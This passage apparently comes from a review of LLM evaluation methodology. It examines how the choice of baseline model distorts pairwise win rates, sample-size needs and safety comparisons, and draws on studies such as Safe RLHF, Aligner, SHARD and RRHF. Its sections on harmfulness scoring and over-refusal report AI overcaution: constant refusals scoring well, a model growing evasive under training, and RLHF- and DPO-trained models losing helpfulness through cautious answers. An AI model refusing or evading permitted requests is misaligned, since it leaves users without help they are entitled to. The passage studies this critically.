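Some differing verdicts are also noise. When Yorke reran an identical set-up, verdicts on close calls changed most often. On prompts that the judge had scored as exactly even, 43% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% where its preference had been strongest. A well-matched baseline produces more close calls, so it adds noise as well as information. An evaluator can reduce this noise by judging each prompt several times and averaging the verdicts, or by using more prompts.

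### How many prompts a small advantage takes

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts an evaluator needs with a *sign test*. This test ignores prompts on which A and B get the same verdict and counts how often A does better on the rest. If the methods are equally good, A should do better about half the time. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage for A, and at most a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't exist. For a 55-to-45 advantage, the number of informative comparisons is

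$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5 + 0.842\times\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2 \approx 617.$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Dividing $n$ by the baseline's informativeness gives the total number of prompts:

| A's advantage on informative prompts | Informative comparisons | Total prompts, o3-mini as baseline | Total prompts, o3 as baseline |
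|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65 to 35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70 to 30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is enough to detect a 60-to-40 advantage with either baseline. It is too few to detect a 55-to-45 advantage even with the most informative baseline, and many alignment papers report improvements of about that size.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It uses a one-sided test, which only checks whether A is better. A two-sided test, which could also find that A is worse, needs about 783 informative comparisons. The calculation also averages informativeness over all pairs of models, including very unequal ones. Two versions of the same model will often get the same verdict, so a developer comparing them needs still more prompts.

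Using the degree of preference slightly reduces the number of prompts needed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran simulations with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives more weight to larger differences between verdicts. With a 5-point advantage and 54% of comparisons informative, it needed 930 prompts, while the sign test needed 1,143.

They also tested whether more data would make up for a poor baseline, using random subsets of 50 to 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the average baseline's agreement with the human ranking rose with the number of prompts and matched that of the all-pairs ranking at around 600. With o3 as the baseline, agreement stayed far lower. Random error can't fully explain this gap, because it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. A likely explanation is that using o3 as the baseline ranks the other models mainly by their answers to the minority of prompts on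 which they can compete with it, and those prompts may not be typical of the benchmark.

Adding more baselines is another option. In this experiment, a randomly chosen baseline had an average tau of .92 with the all-pairs ranking, so extra baselines could raise tau by at most .08. Choosing o3 instead of a random model lowered it by .10.

### Is the baseline as important as the judge?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge, though researchers usually take more care over the judge. Across their five judges, the all-pairs ranking's tau with the human ranking ranged from .333 for the smaller Qwen3 judge to .514 for the larger GPT-OSS judge, a difference of about .18 (the paper's text misprints this as "1.81"). With the judge held fixed, the gap between the best and worst baselines was between .18 and .31.

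The paper is inconsistent about the second range. For DeepSeek-V3, human correlations range from .371 to .562 in the summary but from .324 to .581 in the full list of baselines, which is the source of the figures in the table above. The all-pairs figures also differ. The gap between the best and worst baselines, calculated from the full lists, ranges from .16 to .30 across the five judges, so the conclusion still holds.

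Comparing extremes, however, exaggerates the baseline's effect relative to the judge's, because the largest gap tends to grow with the number of options, and there were 22 baselines but only five judges. The standard deviation, a fairer measure, was between .04 and .07 across baselines, depending on the judge, and about .07 across judges. Changing the baseline therefore typically matters slightly less than changing the judge. But many evaluators make the serious mistake of choosing the strongest model available as the baseline.

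### Scores bunched near the bottom

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) ran into what looked like a floor effect in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*. Their method makes training data from web pages. One model writes an instruction that a passage could answer, a filter keeps the best matches, and another model rewrites the passage as a better answer. They trained Llama 2 70B on this data and, separately, on several rival datasets.

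Their main results use the first version of AlpacaEval, with text-davinci-003 as baseline. They put the AlpacaEval 2.0 results in an appendix, explaining that the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were too close together for the gaps to be significant. The appendix also has scores from a second judge, Claude 3 Opus. These are the raw win rates for six of the nine datasets:

| Training data | Against text-davinci-003, GPT-4 as judge | Against GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Against GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus as judge |
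|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 91.7% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
| Web text, rewritten only | 90.5% | 12.7% | 15.3% |
| ShareGPT (users' ChatGPT logs) | 88.6% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| ClueWeb (an earlier version of the method) | 88.2% | 11.9% | 10.3% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 86.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Self-instruct | 78.5% | 7.1% | 6.6% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, seven of the nine datasets fall within 1.2 points of each other. At a win rate of 12% on 805 prompts, random error alone is about 1.1 points per score, so Nguyen and colleagues were right not to conclude much from the gaps.

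But the strong baseline can't be the main cause of the bunching. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.09 at a win rate of 90% and 0.11 at 12%, so the curve is slightly steeper near 12%, where the scores bunched, than near 90%. Against text-davinci-003, the full method's odds of winning were 1.5 times those of the ClueWeb model. If that ratio had held against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method would have scored nearly 17% instead of 12%.

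The third column of scores suggests that the small gaps in the second column are due to the judge. The baseline is the same, but with Claude 3 Opus as judge the same seven datasets spread over 6.7 points, and the full method is again clearly ahead of ClueWeb. Most of the rival datasets contain answers by OpenAI models, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled scores may favour models trained on GPT-4's answers. A similar preference in the raw scores could have narrowed the gaps.

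The choice of benchmark for the main results also affected how large the improvement looked. The full method leads ClueWeb by 3.6 points in the main results and by 0.2 points in the appendix. Scores bunched near one end of the scale are a good reason to distrust a small gap, but a weak reason to prefer another benchmark whose scores are just as close to the other end.

Low scores can still rank models well if the models differ enough. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten assistants, each trained from the same base model by a different AI agent over up to six days. The assistants scored only 1.9 to 11.2 on Arena-Hard v2.0. Human voters, who compared them blind, spread them over 365 points on a scale where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. The benchmark's ranking still had a correlation of .85 with the human ranking.

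Converting to odds recovers most of the distance between the models. The odds at a score of 11.2 are 6.5 times those at 1.9, and a gap of 365 points means odds of about 8 to 1. The match is rough because Arena-Hard scores are not plain win rates. When models are this far apart, a floor effect makes the differences look small but mostly preserves their order. The order is much more likely to be wrong when the methods are close, as they usually are when a paper compares a new alignment method with the previous one.

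### Choosing a baseline, and when to replace it

Don-Yehiya and colleagues end with a decision tree, which recommends a separate baseline only as a last resort:

1. If one system is the natural point of comparison, such as a newly trained model that its developers want to compare with existing ones, use that system as the baseline. Draw no conclusions about how the other systems compare with each other.
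2. If there is no natural baseline and there are at most three systems, compare every pair. For three systems this takes three judgments per prompt, the same as comparing each of them with an outside baseline.
3. If there are four or more systems but the question concerns only some of the pairs, compare those pairs directly. A paper might compare its new method with a standard one, and a cheaper version of the method with both.
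4. If the aim is a full ranking of four or more systems, choose a baseline from the middle. Existing leaderboards can help to rule out the strongest and weakest candidates. Test the choice on a small sample first, and report its informativeness with the results.

In the experiments, a sample of ten prompts and at least three models was enough to estimate the informativeness of all 22 baselines. The estimates had a correlation above .86 with the full results and always placed the least informative baselines in the bottom three.

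Whether a baseline is "mediocre" depends on the models under test. Roughly half of them should beat it on a typical prompt, so a good baseline for one group can be a bad one for another. For the Llama 2 models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, text-davinci-003 was too weak a baseline and GPT-4 Turbo was too strong, and one between the two would have put their win rates nearer 50%. A leaderboard that covers both small open models and the strongest commercial ones may have no single suitable baseline, which is one argument for WildBench's use of three.

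The right choice also changes over time. As developers release stronger models, a fixed baseline falls towards the bottom of the group, and scores that were once spread out begin to bunch near the ceiling. This had already happened to text-davinci-003 when GPT-4 beat it on 95% of prompts. The same change can improve a baseline that started out too strong. For example, o3, the worst baseline in 2025's group of 22, could become a good one for a group of newer models that beat it about half the time. Evaluators therefore need to recheck how informative a baseline is as models improve, and if they replace it, they must run the older models again before comparing old scores with new ones.

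## Harmful reference outputs in safety evaluation

Researchers who train a model to be safer often compare its answers with those of a model without safety training, or with the harmful answers their method is meant to correct. The judge then picks the less harmful answer, so almost any cautious answer wins. Such comparisons have produced win rates above 95%, sometimes for methods that do no better than an ordinary chatbot given suitable instructions.

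### Why "less harmful than this" is an easy test

Suppose a user with a pest problem asks how to make a poison at home, and the reference output gives complete instructions. The tested system might explain the danger and suggest a safe product, refuse in one sentence, make vague remarks about chemistry, or give the same instructions with one step missing. All four answers are less harmful than the reference, so a judge told to choose the less harmful answer should prefer each of them. But the refusal and the vague remarks are useless, and the incomplete instructions are still dangerous.

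All four answers win against the complete instructions, so this prompt doesn't help compare them. A careful, useful reply would be a better reference output, because the incomplete instructions would lose to it on harmlessness and the refusal would lose to it on helpfulness.

Evaluators inflate win rates most when they use only prompts on which the baseline gave a harmful answer. An unaligned model answers many dangerous requests harmlessly, sometimes because it misunderstands them, and a tested system then has to compete with a harmless answer. Selecting prompts this way leaves only the comparisons that are easy to win.

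### What a constant refusal would score

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) measures the same models in both absolute and comparative terms, so its figures show how the two are related. Its method separates helpfulness from harmlessness, which ordinary RLHF combines in a single judgment. Crowdworkers rank each pair of answers separately on each, and they also label each answer safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. One model learns to predict helpfulness and another learns to predict harm. Training then makes the assistant more helpful while keeping its average predicted harm below a limit.

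Three rounds of this training turned Alpaca-7B into Beaver-v3. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. These are *harmful-response rates*, which come from judging each answer on its own.

An illustration shows what win rate such figures would produce. Assume that the two models' harmful answers fall on prompts independently of each other. Assume also that the judge always prefers the safe answer when only one of the two is harmful, and otherwise tosses a coin. There are then three possibilities:

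- Alpaca's answer is harmful and Beaver-v3's is safe on 0.5308 × 0.9755 = 51.8% of prompts. Beaver-v3 wins all of these.
- Alpaca's answer is safe and Beaver-v3's is harmful on 0.4692 × 0.0245 = 1.1% of prompts. Beaver-v3 loses all of these.
- Both answers are safe or both are harmful on the remaining 47.1%. Beaver-v3 wins half of these.

The total is 51.8% + 23.5%, or about 75%. More generally, if $h$ is a system's harmful-response rate,

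$$\text{win rate} = 50\% + \frac{h_{\text{baseline}} - h_{\text{method}}}{2}.$$

Now replace Beaver-v3 with a program that answers every prompt with the same refusal. Its harmful-response rate is zero, so the formula gives it a higher win rate than Beaver-v3:

| Tested system | All prompts | Only prompts where Alpaca's answer was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v3 (2.45% harmful) | 75.3% | 98.8% |
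| A system twice as harmful (4.9%) | 74.1% | 97.6% |
| A constant refusal (0%) | 76.5% | 100% |

Selecting the prompts raises Beaver-v3's score from about 75% to about 99% without changing the model. Replacing Alpaca with a baseline that is harmful on 5% of prompts would lower the score to about 51%.

Only the second column depends on the assumption of independence. The first column follows from the two harmful-response rates alone, because wins minus losses always equals the difference between them. If all of Beaver-v3's harmful answers fell on prompts where Alpaca's answer was also harmful, they would make up 4.6% of the selected prompts, and Beaver-v3's win rate on those selected prompts would be 97.7% instead of 98.8%.

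Under this formula, unlike the logistic curve, the gap between two methods' scores is half the gap between their harmful-response rates, whatever the baseline. A more harmful baseline therefore raises every score by the same amount. The gap between scores is small, since doubling the number of harmful answers lowers a method's score by only 1.2 points.

Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 and human evaluators compare the models in pairs and converted the results to Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Beaver-v3's harmlessness score was 268 points above Alpaca's with GPT-4 as judge and 238 points above it with human judges. These leads correspond to win rates of about 82% and 80%, though the conversion is approximate because the scores come from fitting all pairs among four models. Both rates are somewhat above the illustration's 75%, which assumed that judges choose at random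 between two safe answers. The likely reason is that evaluators also tended to prefer Beaver-v3 when both answers were safe or both were harmful.

Beaver-v3's helpfulness score rose by 245 points with GPT-4 as judge and by 364 with human judges, which could not have happened if the model refused every prompt. The harmlessness comparison alone could not have ruled out constant refusal.

Dai and colleagues say they started from Alpaca because it produces both harmful and harmless answers, which makes improvement easy to see. That is a sensible reason, but a baseline that is harmful half the time is much less useful for comparing two finished methods that are each harmful a few percent of the time.

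### One corrector, eleven baselines

We can see the baseline's effect directly with a tool that works on top of other models, because the tool can stay the same while the baseline changes. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such a tool in *Aligner*. It reads a question and another model's answer, then writes a corrected answer, copying whatever needs no change. They trained it on questions, original answers, and revisions of those answers by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators.

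They attached one 7-billion-parameter corrector to 11 models without retraining it, and compared each model's corrected answers with its original ones. Two of the test sets, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, consist largely of requests that invite harmful answers, and each contributed 700 prompts. These are the harmlessness results for seven of the models:

| Model that wrote the original answers | Gain on BeaverTails | Gain on HarmfulQA | HarmfulQA gain as a win rate |
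|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 47.0% | 70.7% | 85% |
| Claude 2 | 30.3% | 42.1% | 71% |
| Vicuna-33B | 55.9% | 33.6% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 25.8% | 28.0% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.3% | 7.0% | 54% |
| Beaver-7B | 12.0% | 6.0% | 53% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 2.4% | 4.1% | 52% |

The appendix defines the gain as

$$\omega = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}} \times 100\%.$$

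A gain of 0% means parity, and the win rate is half the gain plus 50 percentage points. The corrector beats Alpaca's original answers 85% of the time and those of Llama 2 70B Chat 52% of the time. Meta had already trained the Llama model extensively for safety, which left little harm to remove. Quoting only the Alpaca result would make the corrector look far more effective than it would be on a model that someone might deploy.

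Harmful original answers don't explain every row. GPT-4 and Claude 2 also had safety training, yet the corrector improved their answers considerably. Ji and colleagues instructed the GPT-4 judge to avoid ties, so it often had to choose between two harmless answers. They also observed that GPT-4's tendency to refuse produced some answers that scored low on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the corrector improved these by adding information. The gain of 28.0% therefore doesn't mean that at least 28% of GPT-4's original answers were harmful.

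Like WildBench's average, the 7B corrector's average harmlessness gain depends on the choice of baselines. It is 23.8% over all 11 models and both test sets, but would be 17.6% without Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-33B.

The paper reports the corrector's average helpfulness gain as 68.9% in the abstract and conclusion but 21.9% in the main text. Both appear to be correct averages of different columns in the results. The smaller figure matches the average for BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, and the larger matches the average for two other test sets, one of emotional conversations and one of dialogues to summarise. As win rates, they are about 61% and 84%. The abstract sets the 68.9% beside a harmlessness gain of 23.8%, which was measured on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, where the helpfulness gain was 21.9%.

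Ji and colleagues also ran a more demanding comparison. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with three standard alignment methods and compared the resulting models with the original Alpaca with the corrector attached. With their own training data, the corrector's harmlessness gain was 21.9% over RLHF, but only 0.4% over supervised fine-tuning and 0.1% over DPO. Its helpfulness gains over the three methods ranged from 23.1% to 49.1%. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO could therefore also produce the large harmlessness gain over unaligned Alpaca, and the corrector's advantage over them was in helpfulness.

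### Corrected answers against harmful originals

Two papers by researchers at IBM and their collaborators use this design and get win rates closer to the maximum. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) had three base models, which have had no training as assistants, answer prompts from six test sets, and then had five other models correct the answers. Three of the five were specialised correctors, including the one by Ji and colleagues. The other two were *instruct models*, general-purpose assistants given written instructions but no special training in correction.

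A panel of three language models voted on which answer in each pair was harmless. A second panel, of three reward models, scored general quality. The table gives the range of average win rates across the six test sets. The last column gives the range across the three base models of scores on StrongREJECT, which rates each answer to 313 forbidden requests on its own, from 0 (safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible).

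| Corrector | Win rate, language-model panel | Win rate, reward-model panel | Absolute harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-aligner | 98.5–99.6% | 92.5–99.0% | 0.113–0.212 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 95.2–98.7% | 75.3–96.8% | – |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89.8–94.4% | 78.4–92.1% | – |
| Corrector by Ji and colleagues | 89.0–95.0% | 73.3–94.7% | 0.026–0.079 |
| Ethical-aligner | 33.2–63.3% | 16.7–51.4% | 0.057–0.102 |
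| No correction | – | – | 0.305–0.446 |

When judged by the language-model panel, Llama 3 8B Instruct beat the base models' answers at least 95% of the time on average. A general-purpose assistant given a paragraph of instructions can therefore achieve most of a specialised corrector's 99% win rate.

The comparative and absolute results also rank the specialised correctors differently. Granite-aligner has the highest win rates but left more harm than either of the other two on all three base models. Ethical-aligner has by far the lowest win rates but left at most about half as much harm as Granite-aligner on one base model, and somewhat less on the other two.

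The disagreement probably arises partly because the correctors were compared against different reference outputs. Granite-aligner rewrites only the answers that it flags as harmful, and on BeaverTails it flagged 67% of the harmful answers. Ethical-aligner rewrote nearly all answers, including harmless ones. Granite-aligner won 100% of its comparisons on one base model's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. That score would be hard to reach if the comparisons included answers that it had left unchanged, so the win rates probably cover only the answers that it rewrote. If so, its win rate is high partly because nearly all of its reference outputs were harmful and the harmful answers that it missed were left out. StrongREJECT does count missed answers, but the two tests use different prompts, so selection may not explain the whole disagreement.

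The language models on the judging panel also agreed with each other least where win rates were highest. Their overall Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Azmat and colleagues take the pattern to mean that judges agree more when an answer contains harm. A simpler explanation is that alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is almost all of the agreement when nearly every verdict is a win. A low alpha alongside a 99% win rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the judges.

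*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used only harmful reference outputs. The paper describes a system of small add-ons to a model. A router identifies the type of harm in an answer and passes the answer to one of six correctors, each trained on one type. For training and testing, the researchers needed harmful answers with safe counterparts. From SafeRLHF, a public set of answer pairs, they kept only the pairs in which annotators had labelled one answer safe and the other unsafe. From HarmfulQA, they took the opening answers of conversations that the dataset's makers had classed as unsafe. The evaluation compared each correction with the unsafe original.

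The results allow a useful comparison, because the same model, Granite 3.3 2B Instruct, appears with no further training, with a single corrector chosen for the type of harm, and with the full routed system. These are unweighted averages over the six types of harm:

| Test set and judge | No further training | Single trained correctors | Full routed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, Llama 70B | 98.7% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
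| SafeRLHF, Mixtral 24B | 94.0% | 93.8% | 90.7% |
| HarmfulQA, Llama 70B | 99.3% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| HarmfulQA, Mixtral 24B | 95.8% | 96.2% | 97.7% |

The trained correctors win almost every comparison, but Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the untrained Granite models perform similarly. The full system does worse than the untrained model in three of the four table rows. The larger Granite model shows the same pattern, except on HarmfulQA with the Mixtral judge, where training raised its win rate from 94% to 98%.

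With the Llama judge on SafeRLHF, the untrained model starts at a win rate of 98.7%, so even a perfect corrector could gain only 1.3 points. The results therefore don't show that training a corrector achieves nothing. The test can detect a poor corrector, since Mixtral 8x7B Instruct averaged only 83% with that judge and 74% with the other, but it can't distinguish a good corrector from an excellent one. The paper has stronger evidence for a benefit that doesn't depend on the win rate. The add-ons reuse computations that the base model has already made, which keeps the delay before a correction roughly constant as a conversation grows.

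### When the original answer is the right baseline

The defence of these designs is that a correction tool is meant to improve a particular model's answers, so the original answer is the natural baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline where one exists. Comparing the corrected answer with another chatbot's would mix the effect of the tool with the difference between the two underlying models.

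This defence is sound for the claim that adding the tool to this model makes its answers less harmful on prompts like these. Someone who already runs the model needs that evidence to decide whether to install the tool. If the test includes harmless original answers, it can also show whether the tool makes good answers worse.

The comparison doesn't support several stronger claims that a high win rate may suggest:

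- **The corrected answers are safe.** They may only be less harmful than the originals. StrongREJECT gave answers corrected by Granite-aligner an average harm score of up to 0.212.
- **The tool is better than other methods.** Supervised fine-tuning and DPO matched the harmlessness of the corrector that Ji and colleagues built, and an untrained Granite model matched trained ones.
- **The tool will help a safer model just as much.** The gain over Llama 2 70B Chat was a small fraction of the gain over Alpaca.
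- **The corrected answers are useful.** A constant refusal would do at least as well when harmlessness is the only criterion.

Selecting only harmful originals also narrows the first, legitimate claim, because the win rate then measures only how well the tool repairs answers that need repair. It doesn't measure how often the tool misses harmful answers or needlessly rewrites harmless ones, and both matter to anyone who installs it.

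### When the baseline is already safe

A safe baseline produces the opposite result. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set out to make models more helpful on sensitive prompts without making them less safe. The model rewrites a user's prompt to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then revises its original answer to meet that need. It then trains on the revised answers that a judge considered more helpful than the originals.

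The baseline was each model's own original answer, as in the correction studies, but the seven models had already undergone safety training and often refused. Before the final training step, a language-model judge compared the revised answers with the originals. It judged harmlessness a tie in 90.6% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and the test set. With ties counted as half, every model's harmlessness win rate was within 5 points of 50%. This is consistent with the formula from the Alpaca illustration, which implies that no method can score much above 50% if the baseline is almost never harmful.

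The researchers aimed for a score of 50% because they wanted to preserve safety while improving helpfulness, though that score would look like failure beside Granite-aligner's 99%. For Qwen3.5 27B, the judge found the revised answer more helpful on 70.1% of prompts in one test set and less helpful on 3.7%.

The helpfulness gain, like the harmlessness gain over an unaligned baseline, is measured against answers that are easy to beat. A refusal gives the user nothing, so almost any substantive answer is more helpful. On prompts that annotators classed as explicitly harmful, where the original answers were typically refusals, the revised answers won 63.4% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 21.4%, averaged over the seven models. On benign prompts they won 31.9% and lost 32.0%.

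Ties also don't prove that either answer is safe, since two equally harmful answers also tie. Manoranjan and colleagues therefore added absolute tests of the trained models. A separate safety classifier judged between 91.5% and 100% of their answers safe. On HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful behaviour, the models complied with between 0.25% (Qwen3.5 27B) and 38.8% (Mistral 7B) of requests. Yet Mistral 7B's revised answers had tied with its originals on at least 90% of prompts in the earlier comparison. HarmBench uses different and more adversarial prompts, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the ties might have assumed that all seven models were about equally safe.

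The breakdown for Mistral 7B appears to contain an error. The paper lists compliance of 76% on ordinary harmful requests and 18.5% on requests for copyrighted text, but the overall figure of 38.8% is correct only if these two numbers are swapped. Copyright would then be the model's weakest category, as it is for two of the other models.

### Absolute and comparative harmlessness

Absolute and comparative measures can rank the same models differently even when the baseline isn't especially harmful. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, found this at Anthropic while testing whether a model could learn to behave well from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They began with a partly trained helpful assistant and continued its training in three ways:

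- with AI feedback based on the single principle
- with the same feedback plus human judgments of helpfulness
- with human judgments of helpfulness plus AI feedback based on an earlier, longer list of principles about harm.

For the comparative measure, crowdworkers held conversations in which they saw two models' answers at each turn and chose one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores for harmlessness. For the absolute measure, they took a model trained on human ratings to score conversations from 0 (no harm) to 4 (high harm) and applied it to answers to 64 prompts designed to provoke harm.

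The model trained on the single principle alone was the safest of the three by the absolute measure, and it grew safer throughout training. By the comparative measure, it matched the model trained on the longer list after 250 training steps but had fallen behind by step 750. The measures diverged because the model became more evasive. Without helpfulness data to counteract this, it increasingly declined to engage and referred people to human experts. An evasive answer to a dangerous question contains little harm, so the absolute score improved. But the researchers had told the crowdworkers to penalise evasiveness whenever both answers were harmless, so the Elo score fell.

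The "harmlessness" Elo score therefore partly measured helpfulness. Kundu and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different notions of harmfulness and need not be correlated. Neither is wrong, but a reader needs to know the judges' instructions to interpret the scores. A drop in a harmlessness score would normally suggest that a model had become more dangerous, but here it meant that the model had become less willing to answer.

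The same instruction would change the constant-refusal calculation. In the illustration, the judge chose at random when both answers were safe, and the refusal beat Alpaca 77% of the time. If the judge instead preferred Alpaca's answer whenever it was safe, the refusal would win only on the 53% of prompts where Alpaca was harmful, while Beaver-v3, if it gave real answers, would stay at about 75%. The instruction would not help on prompts selected because Alpaca's answer was harmful, since it would never apply and the refusal would still win 100% of the time.

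In another part of the study, Kundu and colleagues used a refusal as the reference point. They scored answers to questions about traits such as a stated desire for power, and set zero at the score of "I can't help you with that." Each model's score therefore shows whether its answers were better than a refusal.

### Over-refusal

*Over-refusal* means declining requests that are safe to answer. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the question contains the word "kill". Absolute measures of harm don't detect over-refusal any better than comparative ones do, because a model that refuses every request has a harmful-response rate of 0%.

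An experiment by Ji and colleagues shows how easily training can move a model in this direction. They used their corrector's output to train Alpaca-7B in three ways, then compared each new model with the original Alpaca. The figures are again wins minus losses, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA:

| Training method | Harmlessness gain | Helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +63.7% | +14.0% |
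| RLHF | +62.6% | −38.9% |
| DPO | +57.1% | −51.3% |

On harmlessness alone, the three methods look almost equally successful. On helpfulness, one model improved on Alpaca and the other two were much worse than Alpaca. Ji and colleagues attribute the losses to cautious answers with little information, and note that refusing is an easy way to improve safety.

Helpfulness on dangerous prompts is still an indirect measure of over-refusal, because refusing is sometimes the right response to them. A direct test needs safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution, labels each prompt by whether a model should refuse it. Manoranjan and colleagues present their XSTest results as an evaluation of over-refusal, but report results only for the 200 prompts that a model should refuse. Their models refused between 81.5% and 95.5% of these. This is evidence that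 the models still refuse when they should, but it doesn't measure how often they refuse safe prompts.

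## Dataset answers and untuned models as baselines

Papers that introduce an alignment method often compare it with one of two baselines that take almost no effort to obtain: the answer marked "chosen" in a preference dataset, or the model before the new training step. Most competent methods beat both, so a high win rate against either is weak evidence that a method improves on existing ones.

### What "chosen" means

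Each pair in a preference dataset has a "chosen" answer, which was preferred, and a "rejected" one. The "chosen" label means only that the answer seemed better than one alternative, so a chosen answer can still be bad.

Suppose one model wrote both answers independently and annotators always picked the better one. If the same model writes a third answer, each of the three is equally likely to be the best. The new answer therefore beats the chosen one a third of the time, even though the model has not improved. Labelling mistakes make the chosen answers even easier to beat.

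HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022 for training helpful and harmless assistants, is a common source of such answers. Crowdworkers talked to Anthropic's early models and compared two answers at each turn. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 to clean the dataset. They asked it four times which answer in each pair was better, and removed four kinds of pair:

- **Empty:** at least one answer is blank.
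- **Repetitive:** the two answers are identical.
- **Vague:** GPT-4 split its four votes evenly.
- **Toxic:** the chosen answer is itself toxic. One such answer tells the user, "I think you need to get a new mom."

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Empty | Repetitive | Vague | Toxic | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 76,256 | 54 | 548 | 2,368 | 634 | 4.7% |
| Mixed test set | 5,103 | 4 | 34 | 175 | 39 | 4.9% |
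| Helpfulness test set | 2,341 | 4 | 2 | 72 | 18 | 4.1% |
| Harmlessness test set | 2,307 | 4 | 0 | 116 | 903 | 44.3% |

The cleaning removed about one pair in twenty from most of the dataset but nearly half of the harmlessness test set, mostly because the chosen answers were toxic. A method may beat these answers on harmlessness just by avoiding toxic replies. Safety evaluations that use harmful reference outputs are easy to win for the same reason.

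The labels are a larger problem than the defective pairs. GPT-4 preferred the rejected answer at least three times out of four on 20,938 training pairs, 29% of those Liu and colleagues kept. If GPT-4 was right, and labeling mistakes were equally likely on all pairs, a chosen answer would beat a new answer from the same model only 57% of the time. If the mistakes were mostly on close calls, the figure would be closer to two thirds.

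GPT-4's verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. It was told to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the crowdworkers had judged one or the other. The chosen answer also always came first, so position bias may have affected the count.

Despite these findings, Liu and colleagues used chosen answers from their cleaned test set as a baseline. They trained separate versions of Alpaca-7B with four reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. One of the reward models, Beaver-7B, picked the better answer in 46% of the test pairs, slightly worse than chance. Human evaluators still preferred the answers of the assistant trained with Beaver-7B in 51% of comparisons and the chosen answers in 25%, for a win rate of 63%. With the best reward model, the win rate was 89%.

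This baseline could therefore distinguish good reward models from bad ones. But a 63% win rate after training on such a poor signal suggests that Alpaca could beat many chosen answers before PPO. The study has no result for Alpaca without PPO to confirm this.

### RRHF against two opponents

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared their method, RRHF, with both the dataset's chosen answers and a trained competitor. They designed RRHF as a simpler alternative to PPO that keeps one or two models in memory during training instead of four.

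For each HH-RLHF prompt, they sampled four answers from Alpaca-7B and added the dataset's chosen and rejected answers. A reward model scored all six. Training then reduced a ranking loss,

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $p_i$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives it. The loss is positive whenever the model finds a worse answer more probable than a better one. A second term trains the model to imitate the answer with the highest reward.

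Human annotators then compared RRHF's answers with three opponents, on 100 pairs each:

| Opponent | RRHF wins | Ties | RRHF loses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers from HH-RLHF | 59 | 30 | 11 | 74% |
| Alpaca-7B trained with PPO | 27 | 48 | 25 | 51% |
| RRHF after a second round of training | 0 | 90 | 10 | 45% |

The 74% result against the chosen answers supports the conclusion that RRHF produces better answers than the dataset contains. Yuan and colleagues describe the dataset's answers as human-written, but Anthropic's models wrote them, so the result does not show that RRHF outperforms human writers. It also does not show any advantage over other alignment methods.

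The comparison between RRHF and PPO does address that question, and it found no clear difference. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 58%. The paper's abstract calls the two methods comparable, which fits the evidence, but a lead of two wins can't support the main text's claim that RRHF outperforms PPO. The annotators also gave identical verdicts on only 57.7% of the pairs they all labelled.

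We can use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how PPO would have done against the dataset's chosen answers. RRHF's odds against them are 74/26, or about 2.8, and PPO's odds against RRHF are 49/51. Multiplying these gives PPO odds of about 2.7, which is a win rate of about 73%. PPO, the method RRHF was meant to replace, would therefore have done almost as well against the dataset as RRHF did.

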